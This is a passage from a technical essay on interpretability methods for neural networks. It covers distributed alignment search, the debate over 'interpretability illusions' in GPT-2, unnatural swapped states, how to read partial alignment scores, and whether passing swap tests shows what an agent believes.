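But swapping along the diagonal between them, the direction (0.71, 0.71), does have an effect. If the door is shut in the base and open in the source, the two states are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Their coordinates along the diagonal are −0.71 and 0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) to the base, which gives (0, 1). The second activation is now positive, and the agent moves as if the door were open. Swapping the other way gives (0, −1). If the second activation's values are large enough to outweigh the other route, every swap succeeds.

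Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains only on outputs, so its training objective doesn't penalize such a direction. Makelov and colleagues prove that a direction mixing the two activations equally changes the idle one the most.

Their toy network also includes the path that normally carries the input to the output. It turns an input x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, a swap along the diagonal of the first two activations changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had swapped the third activation, which is the one the network uses.

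### The effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the name that isn't repeated. The variable was the order of the two names. They trained one DAS direction inside the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total that every block adds its output to and later blocks read from.

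The feed-forward block has 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix converts into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on anything later. The experimenters split the DAS direction into a part within those dimensions and a part outside them, then swapped each alone. For the residual stream, they split the direction into a part that three heads known to copy the correct name can read and a part that those heads can't.

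The two sentences in each pair differed only in the order of the names. The first column of results shows by what percentage, on average, the swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the correct name and the repeated name. A value above 100% means that after the swap the model on average prefers the repeated name, as the hypothesis predicts.

| What the experimenters swapped | Gap removed | Swaps that produced the predicted name |
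|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block: all hidden activations | −8% | 0% |
| Feed-forward block: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that affects later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that doesn't | 0% | 0% |
| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part the three heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part they can't | 13.9% | 0.4% |

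In the feed-forward block, swapping activations along the DAS direction removed nearly half of the gap, although copying the whole hidden state slightly widened it. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers eliminated most of the DAS swap's effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test.

When the experimenters used 100 dimensions in the feed-forward block instead of one, the share of predicted answers rose to 13%, but it fell to 2% when they swapped the two parts of each dimension separately. They also trained a direction on a block with random weights, and adding the resulting change to the real block's output removed even more of the gap than the original direction did. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the block's position in the network than on what it has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect to find similar directions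 in most unused feed-forward blocks that lie between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it.

They found a stronger effect in GPT2-XL, a larger model, when they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Swaps could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but this effect also disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't appear to store it, since a small change to the weights can activate an inactive pathway in the same way.

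### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that swaps can have such effects but reject the word "illusion". They describe the test for an illusion as comparing the effect of swapping the full direction with the effect of swapping only the part that affects later layers. The direction counts as illusory if the second effect is much smaller. They object that even a faithful representation can be classed as illusory, because the directions in which activations vary across inputs need not match the directions that affect later layers. A distributed representation will therefore usually include a part that has no effect on later layers.

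Their example is the third activation of the toy network, which the network actually uses to compute its output. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. A swap from input 5 into input 1 that uses only the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction loses 80% of its effect.

This example depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. It also lets the illusory direction pass the test. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and any swap along that direction copies the source's answer. The example therefore can't show whether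 the test works in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find the variable, because GPT-2 completes about 91% of the sentences correctly. The gap measure can also exaggerate small changes. A swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure in their original paper, arguing that several components usually share a task and that three with effects of this size would together change the answer.

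The criticism of the GPT2-XL experiment is harder to answer because each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may not work for others. The hypothesis was also trivial, since it was only that the model returns the source's answer. The GPT-2 Small experiment avoided the first problem by testing on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups still disagree about how to describe a direction like the diagonal. In the ring example, we could describe the pair of activations by its coordinates along the two diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These coordinates are equal in every natural state, so we could say that the network stores the door state twice, with effects that cancel, and that the swap changes only one copy. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for a particular block. They think it unlikely in general, because nearly exact cancellation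 would have to occur in block after block, and because random weights produce the same effect. Wu and colleagues see nothing wrong with a network having several correct descriptions.

Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Whichever description we prefer, an engineer could use the diagonal to control the agent. But in normal operation the pair of activations contributes nothing to the agent's choices, so we can't learn from the successful swaps how the agent takes account of the door.

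### How far swapped states stray

The diagonal swap is an extreme case of a common problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that coordinate swaps always produce natural states only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values occurs naturally.

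An unnatural state does not by itself invalidate a test, because many useful swaps are meant to create new combinations. In the ring, for example, some swaps of the number of steps going right do this.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models, for DAS on Alpaca's price task, for sparse autoencoders, and for adding average differences between activations. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

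Some of these departures are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 0.9 with 0.2 may create a combination of activation values that never occurs naturally, but it doesn't affect the output. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A change that later layers cancel out doesn't matter to a claim about the final answer, but it could mislead a researcher studying those layers.

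Other departures from natural states are misleading. In one of their examples, a network answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between A and B states to one of the B states changes the answer to "A", but only by activating the third unit. The Sokoban experiments also added vectors, so their success rates alone can't rule out a similar effect.

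An unnatural state can also produce the predicted answer in one context and a wrong one in another. Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third possible answer, "C", to the same network. The altered state still gives "A" when the context value is below 0.75, but gives "C" above that. Natural states give "C" only when the value is above 1. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the problem.

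### Training swaps to stay closer to natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce these departures with the *counterfactual latent loss*. For each swap, they collect natural states in which the high-level variables already have the values that the swap should produce. The average of these states is the target, t. If h is the swapped state, the loss is

½‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t)

The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The experimenters add this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual DAS loss. On Alpaca's price task, small weights brought swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The original data contained few suitable targets, so they generated an extra input for each swap.

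They then modified the loss to compare only the subspaces that carry the high-level variables, and trained the alignment with this loss alone. They tested this method on a small network with artificial activations, in which two coordinates determined which of 10 classes an input belonged to and another 16 were noise. Along the two relevant coordinates, the earth mover's distance was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. IIA was above 99% for both.

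The modified loss also gave better results when the experimenters trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, a 0.1 increase in distance was associated with an IIA about 3.4 percentage points lower on the new group. Those runs used three combinations of losses, so other differences between the methods may partly explain the relationship.

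This is good evidence that natural swaps can transfer better, but only in a very simple setting. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that a swap avoids hidden pathways.

The target can also be unnatural. In their three-unit example, the average of the two natural A states activates no unit, so the network doesn't answer "A". Averages are similarly unreliable when natural states lie on a curve, as Llama's representations of months do. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that moving activations along the curved surface formed by natural states produced more natural outputs than moving them in a straight line.

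### Checks a researcher can run

Researchers can first measure how far each swapped state is from natural states with the same intended values. For the door variable in the ring, every combination of goal and door state occurs naturally, so they always have a natural state to compare with. If a swap creates a combination that doesn't occur naturally, they can compare the result only with the overall range of natural states.

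Whether a check detects an unnatural state depends on what it measures. In the two-activation example, the swapped state (0, 1) has the same length as the natural states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so checking only length would miss the problem. In a layer with thousands of activations, even a full distance measure can miss a small change that strongly affects later layers.

A swapped state may be far from natural states and still be harmless. To test this, Grant and colleagues suggest isolating the part of the state that lies outside the range of its nearest natural neighbors, adding that part to many other natural states, and checking whether the outputs change. The test can miss changes that appear only in untested contexts.

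Researchers can also test the parts of a subspace separately, as in the GPT-2 experiment, and compare the results with those from copying the component's whole state. A direction is suspect if it works only in combination with a part that later layers ignore. But the split is exact only where the next step is a single matrix. In GPT-2's residual stream, every direction affected at least one later component, so the experimenters considered only three heads. Copying the whole state is a fair comparison only when the two inputs differ only in the variable being tested, because otherwise it changes other variables too.

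Another option is to restrict the search to directions in which natural states differ. In the toy network, this leaves only (1, 0, 1), and a swap along it copies the whole state. The restriction is weaker when natural states differ along more than one dimension. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example in which a swap along the best permitted direction still has an effect about 21% larger than copying the whole state.

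*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead chooses subspaces that are as statistically independent as possible. This should exclude the two diagonals in the ring example, because their coordinates always match in natural states. But some variables that a network uses are correlated, and a search for independent subspaces may fail to separate them.

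Neighboring layers provide further evidence, because DAS should find a variable at several points if the residual stream carries it from one component to another. For the order of the names in GPT-2, Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of about 11% just before layer 8 and 69% just after it. IIA was 48% at the output of the layer's attention heads and about 0% at the output of its feed-forward block, so the heads probably write the variable. Makelov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how much each component adds along the residual-stream direction. Only the heads known to suppress the repeated name added different amounts for the two orders.

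Agreement among neighboring feed-forward blocks is much weaker evidence, because the illusion should appear in all of them. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, since a network may compute a variable in one layer and use it in the next.

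## What a partial or failed alignment shows

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 78% can mean several things. The high-level model may be right about some inputs and wrong about others. If every swap among 883 of 1,000 inputs succeeds and every swap involving the other 117 fails, the score is 0.883², or 78%. The model may be slightly wrong about all the inputs, so that each one takes part in some failures. It may lack a variable that the network uses. Or it may be right, but the search may have found only part of the subspace that carries the variable. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that an explanation with a score in this range could be mostly successful or completely misleading. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at which swaps fail.

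### Finding the inputs for which a hypothesis works

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn the pattern of failures into a graph. Each input is a point, and a line connects two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. In a clique, which is a group where every input is connected to every other, the high-level model matches the network on every swap. The early BERT studies also looked for such groups, but there a single failed swap was enough to keep an input out. Li and colleagues accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs are connected. Their procedure has four steps:

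1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find an alignment, for instance with distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. Run the swaps for all pairs, build the graph and take out the largest near-clique as one "bucket". Then either repeat this with the remaining inputs or treat them as a second bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to, and test it on new inputs.

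Finding the largest clique in a big graph can take impractically long, so the experimenters start from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keep adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected. This search may miss a larger group.

The third step selects inputs because their swaps succeeded, so IIA in the first bucket is guaranteed to be high. That result supports the hypothesis only if a rule for bucket membership also picks out new inputs whose swaps succeed, which is why the fourth step is needed.

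### A missing variable in a logic task

Li and colleagues first tried this on a version of GPT-2 they had trained to evaluate the formula (o1 and o2) or o3, which it did correctly 99.7% of the time. Each of the three variables records whether two particular symbols in the input match or differ, and each is true half the time. The researchers deliberately began with an incomplete hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment at the last position, as expected, and a weaker one, with an IIA of about 78%, at an earlier position in layer 7.

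The graph for the earlier position split into two groups of inputs, one where "o1 and o2" was false and one where it was true. The earlier position therefore seems to carry only o3. When "o1 and o2" is false, o3 is the same as the final answer, so the two can't be told apart on those inputs.

If the position carries exactly o3, the expected IIA is 81%, close to the measured 78%. A swap would then make the network combine the base's "o1 and o2" with the source's o3, while the hypothesis predicts the source's answer. In half of all swaps, the source's o3 is true, so the network's output and the prediction are both "true". In the other half, they match only if "o1 and o2" has the same value in both inputs. Since "o1 and o2" is true for a quarter of inputs, this happens 62.5% of the time, which adds 31% to the 50% from the first half.

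The bucket where "o1 and o2" is false is more informative, because o3 and the final answer vary within it. When "o1 and o2" is true, the final answer is always "true", so no swap within that bucket should change it. Even a part with no effect on the output would pass every swap test there.

Li and colleagues then added a variable, o4, for "o1 and o2". With DAS, they found a nearly perfect alignment for o4 at one position and a weaker one at an earlier position, in layer 5. Bucketing the weaker alignment produced a group in which o1 was always false, which suggested splitting o4 into o1 and o2. Because o4 is also always false in that group, swapping its value there is again weak evidence. But when they used DAS to search for the variables directly, they found o1 at the layer 5 position and o3 at the layer 7 position.

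The network therefore seems to combine o1 with o2 and then bring in o3. It could have computed (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3) instead, which gives the same answer for every input. The 78% score came from a nearly complete alignment of a different variable, although it looked like a moderately successful alignment of the final answer.

### Partial scores in language models

A harder case is how language models track who goes with what. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model might locate "pie" in the second clause and then retrieve the name from that clause. Earlier research supported this positional hypothesis for two or three clauses. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested it with 20 clauses. It worked at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior in the middle.

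To find out what else was going on, they designed swaps for which rival hypotheses predict different answers. In the base input of one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann.

| What the copied state carries | Answer after the swap |
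|---|---|
| The position of the clause (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the word that answers the question (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

"Pie" is also the source's own answer, so this swap can't distinguish a pointer from a finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate experiment to tell them apart, and concluded that the models use all three mechanisms. Many of the answers that no single mechanism predicted came from clauses near the predicted position, so the position signal is blurred in the middle of the list. The positional hypothesis was therefore imprecise and incomplete. A causal model that combines all three mechanisms predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

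Li and colleagues applied their method to the positional hypothesis alone, using a small Gemma model and lists of ten clauses. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The main bucket held mostly questions about the first three clauses and the last one, and the other bucket held mostly questions about the six in between. The method thus showed where the hypothesis was weak without a plot of the results by position.

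Li and colleagues then tested two classifiers on new inputs. One used only the position of the clause, and swaps among the inputs it selected had an IIA of 90%, with 81% of pairs connected. A pair is connected only if swaps succeed in both directions, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other classifier used sparse autoencoder features from inside the network and reached an IIA of 98%, with 97% of pairs connected. They take this as a sign that the network encodes the boundary between the buckets. A classifier can also improve these figures by accepting fewer inputs, so researchers should report how many it accepts.

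Their third experiment tested which language people speak in a given city. They used a variant of DAS that looks for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that, when swapped, changes the language without affecting other facts about the city, such as its time zone. The IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were connected. Bucketing produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a mixed group with a very low IIA. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace preserves a few coarse language clusters but doesn't represent language in general.

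The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a subspace with no effect would also pass when people speak English in both cities: the hypothesis predicts that the answer will stay "English". Such a subspace would also fail almost every swap between languages, as this one did, and would fully satisfy half of the training objective because it never changes the other facts. Checking whether the failed swaps left the base city's language unchanged would help show whether this subspace has any effect. Geiger, Lu and colleagues required at least one impactful pair in each clique, but requiring a minimum share of impactful pairs in each bucket would be safer.

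### A different model for each kind of input

When a hypothesis works for only some inputs, a second hypothesis may work for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then used DAS to test seven high-level models at each layer. Three models keep one number separate, three add two of the numbers first, and one represents only the total. Up to layer 4, the network carried each number separately. By layer 11, DAS could find only the total. The scores changed gradually between those layers.

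Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore define a combined model, which assigns each input to one of the simple models and leaves the other models' variables empty. One such model might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is at most 3, start with the last two when it is between 4 and 6, and otherwise add all three at once.

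The simple model that has only the total fits every layer perfectly, because it merely restates the relation between input and output. Assigning every input to it would therefore give an IIA of 100%. To prevent this, Pîslar and colleagues also report the strength of the hypothesis, which is the share of inputs assigned to any of the other models. Researchers can usually raise one measure by lowering the other. The measure of strength is generous, though, because a model whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first number counts as much as one that adds two numbers.

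To combine models, the algorithm first ranks the inputs for each model by how many of their swaps succeed, then adds them to a group in that order while the group's average IIA stays above a chosen threshold. It keeps the model with the largest group and repeats the process on the remaining inputs.

The gains from combining models were clearest in a second task, which has 64 possible inputs, such as "not ((not X) and Y)" with particular truth values for X and Y. With the threshold at 100%, no single model in the reported comparisons covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With the threshold at 80%, the single models already covered every input, so combining them gained nothing. A claim about how many inputs a model explains is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding IIA.

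These combinations still describe swaps that the experimenters had already run. The algorithm groups the inputs using the same results it then scores, and it doesn't test swaps between inputs in different groups. A combined model would be more convincing if a short rule determined each input's group and also worked for swaps that weren't used to form the groups.

### Errors in one procedure, or a different procedure

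Suppose the network of the ring-of-rooms agent stores the door state in one part, but only when the goal is B or C. For goals D and E, the agent always goes left, and that part holds the pattern for "open" whether the door is open or not. The agent never makes a wrong move, but eight of the 64 swaps fail when we test the door model. All eight copy that part from a run with goal D or E and the door shut into a run with goal B or C. The door model predicts a move left, but the network receives the pattern for "open" and the agent goes right. The IIA is 87.5%, compared with 75% for a part that has no effect on the agent's moves.

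We could say that the network runs the door model but misrepresents a shut door as open for two of the goals, or that it correctly runs a different procedure that checks the door only when the goal is B or C. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss this choice in general terms, calling the simple model M and the exactly fitting model M*. By the definition of causal abstraction, the network strictly implements only M*.

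But we can construct an M* for any network by writing every exception into the rules. If we always preferred M*, no part of a network could misrepresent anything, because each apparent error would be a correct step in some more complicated procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore think we can talk about intermediate representations only if we sometimes prefer the less accurate model.

Two considerations could favor the hypothesized model, M. The larger system may treat the wrong outputs as errors and tend to correct them, in which case M describes the behavior the system is being pulled toward. M may also be simpler, which may make it better at predicting what the network will do next.

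How much simpler M is than M* depends on the exceptions. Listing which 220 of 1,000 inputs are exceptions takes about 755 bits, while the rule in the logic task, "unless o1 and o2 are both true", takes only a few. M* is a serious alternative to M when the failures follow a short rule like this one. If they are scattered, M* is little more than M plus a long list, and it is more natural to call the failures errors.

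M* seems to be the better description in the ring. The exceptions follow a simple rule, and nothing would push the agent to correct them, because its moves are already right. To get more evidence, an engineer could add a shortcut that makes going right the quicker way to D when the door is open, then train the agent further. If the agent starts checking the door for goal D after a few examples, it probably already had most of a general procedure, as M implies. If it learns this as slowly as it first learned to check the door for B and C, that favors M*.

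### Reasons for a failed alignment

A score no better than the baselines is even harder to interpret, because a network that uses the proposed variable can still fail the test. The table lists seven possible causes.

| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis is wrong | Test rival variables, using swaps for which they predict different answers | A rival passes |
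| The variable is somewhere else | Copy the whole state at every layer and position, using inputs that differ only in this variable | The predicted answer appears at another location |
| The subspace is too small | Repeat the search with more dimensions | The score on held-out pairs rises and then levels off |
| The encoding is non-linear | Use a slightly more flexible alignment map, on both the trained network and an untrained one | Only the trained network's score rises, including on new kinds of input |
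| The network keeps several copies | Swap several locations at once | Joint swaps succeed where single swaps fail |
| The search is inadequate | Use new random starts and more pairs, and search a network known to contain the variable | Scores differ widely between starts, or the search fails on the known network |
| The policy works like a lookup table | Run swaps at every layer, and give the agent unfamiliar inputs | Swaps deep in the network never combine the two inputs, and the agent fails on unfamiliar ones |

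A wrong hypothesis is easy to confuse with a non-linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a network trained on the board game Othello, whose representation of the board appeared to be non-linear. Other researchers later found a linear representation by changing the variable from whether each piece was black or white to whether it belonged to the player about to move. Researchers should therefore try restating the variable before they allow a more flexible map.

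Redundant copies can hide a variable from tests that swap one location at a time. Suppose the ring agent stores the door state in three places and follows the majority. Swapping any one of them never changes the agent's move, so each seems to have no effect, but swapping any two together changes the move as predicted. Testing every pair takes many swaps, since 100 candidate locations make 4,950 pairs. Starting with joint swaps of large parts of the network, and dividing those parts only if the swap works, takes fewer.

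It also helps to compare scores on the training pairs and the held-out pairs. If both are low, the search couldn't fit the hypothesis even to the training pairs, so more examples alone are unlikely to help. If only the held-out score is low, the alignment probably fits details specific to the training pairs, and more varied examples might fix this.

Some failures come from the answers researchers score against. Suppose the second choice in a multiple-choice question is correct, but the network picks the third. If we copy the network's state from that question into another, we would expect the network to pick the third choice there too. A high-level model that always answers correctly predicts the second choice, so the swap counts as a failure even though it transferred the network's choice.

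Li and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding the inputs that the network gets wrong. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) instead takes the predicted answers from the network. Because IIA uses only the high-level model's output, the method doesn't need the rest of that model. The researcher lists the possible answers and states which should follow a swap, such as "the choice in the same position as the source's choice". The method gets everything else it needs from the network's own probabilities for those answers. On science questions, a subspace trained this way matched the network's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers.

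Discarding an agent's mistakes would remove some of the most useful cases, because mistakes can reveal false beliefs. A hypothesis based on a recovered world model can be tested without discarding them, because its predictions already include the mistakes that follow from those beliefs.

### Testing the method on networks with a known answer

Interchange interventions fail at every location if the search is inadequate or if the agent's policy works like a lookup table. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to run the same search on a positive control, a network they know contains the variable. If the search fails there too, its failure on the agent is weak evidence that the agent lacks the variable.

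One way to produce such a network is interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced together with IIA. The researcher chooses a high-level model and assigns each variable to a part of the network in advance. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the network normally and measure the error in its answer.
2. Swap an assigned part between a base and a source, and make the matching swap in the high-level model.
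3. Measure the difference between the network's output after the swap and the high-level model's prediction.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce both errors.

The method works because having a particular causal structure amounts to responding in particular ways to interventions, and training can reward those responses directly.

A network can pass all of these swap tests and still have a second route to the answer through parts not assigned to any variable. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore uses a strict version of the training, which also requires the output to stay the same when the experimenter swaps unassigned parts. It provides 85 small transformers that follow known programs, and one that completes sentences with the name that appears only once. All of them reached 100% on both ordinary and strict IIA on validation inputs.

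The controls need checking as well. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 networks of this kind, but only eight were usable. Of the rest, 21 failed to reproduce the original programs' behavior on held-out inputs after training, and one had a program that took too long to compile.

A control is most informative when it resembles the agent. For the ring, we could train networks of the same design to carry the door state, some in a single direction, some in many dimensions and some in several copies, and then run the search without specifying where the variable is stored. Suppose the search finds the door state in 19 of 20 such networks and never finds it in a network that lacks it. A failure on the agent is then about 20 times as likely if the agent lacks the variable as if it stores the variable in a similar way. If the search succeeds on only half of the controls, a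 failure is only twice as likely. Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because networks trained to carry a variable store it more neatly than ordinarily trained networks do.

Researchers can also test the score itself on systems with known descriptions. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten simulated systems with accepted high-level descriptions. In one, the low-level model simulates individual gas molecules and the high-level model is a gas law. In another, the low-level model simulates the transistors of an old processor chip and the high-level model describes its logic gates. They also made faulty versions of each description and checked whether more than 30 metrics could distinguish them from the correct ones. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, while those that compare only outputs,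 or only what information the system contains, were unreliable.

However, in six further tests, each with one subtle fault, IIA detected only two of the faults. Méloux and colleagues propose another metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, which detected all six. It can compare intermediate variables as well as the final output, and it often sets several variables at once. It also overwrites the parts of the system that the description leaves out, to check that they have no influence. Without this check, it missed two of the faults.

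The check is appropriate when a researcher claims that the omitted parts are irrelevant, but not when a description merely skips a step. For example, the circuit that compares two pairs of inputs leaves out the second hidden layer of the hand-built network, although that layer carries information to the output. Overwriting the layer with noise would change the output, so the metric would show an error even though the circuit is an exact abstraction. The metric also requires a known translation between each variable's values and the low-level states, which researchers seldom have for a trained network.

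Méloux and colleagues also studied how many interventions it takes to detect a faulty description. They used transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and a description that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, which happens a tenth of the time in a list of 10. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, and depended on how rare the error was rather than on the complexity of the network. If a fault affects 1% of interventions, 299 random interventions have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. With only 50, the description would still get a perfect score about 60% of the time.

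### What a failure means for a recovered world model

Suppose researchers derive a world model from the robot's choices and add a planner. They then use interchange interventions to look for a part of the network that represents the model's success rates, which vary with how worn each machine is. No part passes, although the same search works well on the controls. The model may still predict what the robot will do, because it was derived from the robot's choices. If it predicts that the robot will turn left when offered "at most three successes in 10 attempts", the failed interventions give no reason to doubt that prediction.

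A partial or failed alignment also does not refute the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A counterexample would be an agent that meets the theorem's standard of competence but whose recovered probabilities differ from the true ones by more than the error bound. No interchange intervention could provide one, because the theorem does not cover how the network chooses its actions.

The failure counts against the claim that the robot's network computes with these probabilities as the researchers proposed. The network may use a different planner, and the same probabilities might pass the test once someone finds it. If several planners fail on a network where the controls lead us to expect success, an engineer shouldn't count on finding a single estimate to correct, and should be more cautious about using the recovered model to predict how the robot will pursue goals unlike those used to recover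 the model.

If the match is partial, with swaps succeeding for lightly worn machines and failing for badly worn ones, the network may use the proposed estimate only for the lightly worn machines. If so, correcting the estimate should change the robot's decisions about those machines, and the engineer can check whether its decisions about badly worn ones stay the same.

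## Whether passing the test shows what the agent believes

Suppose a part of the ring agent's network passes every swap of the door variable, with a simple alignment map and on new kinds of input. It is tempting to conclude that when this part holds the pattern for "open", the agent believes that the door is open. That conclusion combines three claims:

- The network implements the hypothesized model, because one of its parts plays the causal role of the door variable.
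- That part represents the door, so it can be right or wrong about something outside the network.
- The agent believes what the part represents.

Interchange interventions test whether the network implements the hypothesized model. To show that the part represents the door, we also need a reason to think it is about the door rather than something else, such as the signal. We need a further reason to think the agent believes what the part represents, since the agent could, for example, be merely imagining it.

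Richens and colleagues' theorem recovers a world model from an agent's policy, but they caution that it doesn't show how the agent uses the model, if at all, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Interchange interventions can provide evidence about use, but they don't settle what the agent knows.

### Harding's criteria for representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

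- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She offers them as building blocks that different theories of representation can share, not as a full definition.

Physical systems often carry information about things they don't represent. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. A part of the network that passes every swap of the door variable does carry information about the door, because its patterns for "open" and "shut" must differ if copying them leads to different moves.

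Swaps also give direct evidence about whether the agent uses the information. Harding's own test removes the information instead of replacing it. The experimenter makes the activations less informative about the door, leaves other information intact, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. The ring agent should start making mistakes when its goal is B or C, but it should still go left for D and E, where the door doesn't matter. If it goes wrong there too, the edit has probably damaged something else, such as the agent's record of its goal.

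Misrepresentation is harder to test. Many successful swaps create an error, in one sense. For example, copying in the pattern for "open" makes the agent walk into a shut door. So the part can hold the wrong value, if it is about the door at all.

But this doesn't show whether the network ever misrepresents anything when no experimenter intervenes. To find out, Harding proposes correcting the suspected error and checking whether the output improves. In her example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher edits the activations to mark the word as a noun, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

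An interchange intervention can't guarantee such a correction because, as Harding points out, the state copied from the source may also be wrong. If BERT also takes the noun in the source sentence for a verb, the swap replaces one mistake with another. The researcher therefore has to assume that the network represents the source correctly, although that is part of what needs testing.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant for their purposes, because anything that represents whether a claim is true could assign it the wrong truth value.

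### Why a correct model hides the question

As long as the signal works, "the door is open" and "the signal shows open" are true in exactly the same runs. A researcher could rename the door variable "signal" without changing any rule in the high-level model or the predicted result of any swap, so a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports both descriptions equally. The same is true of a whole world model. Where the agent's subjective model matches the environment, the recovered probabilities describe both, and so does any variable aligned with them.

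The two descriptions make different predictions if the signal sometimes shows "open" when the door is shut. An agent with goal B then goes right and walks into the door, while the aligned part of the network holds the pattern for "open". If an experimenter copies this pattern into a run with goal C and a signal that shows "shut", the agent goes right. A model with a variable for the signal predicts this move, but a model with a variable for the actual door predicts that the agent goes left.

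Random swaps may barely reveal the difference, because the two models make different predictions only when the base's goal is B or C and the source's signal is wrong. If the four goals are equally common and the signal is wrong in 10% of runs, the door model still has an IIA of 95%.

We now know that the variable follows the signal, but not what it represents. The agent has no other way to detect the door, so nothing in its network could track the door better than the signal does. A driver who trusts a broken fuel gauge has a false belief about the fuel, even though that belief follows the gauge. We could likewise say that the aligned part of the network misrepresents the door, or we could say that it correctly represents the signal.

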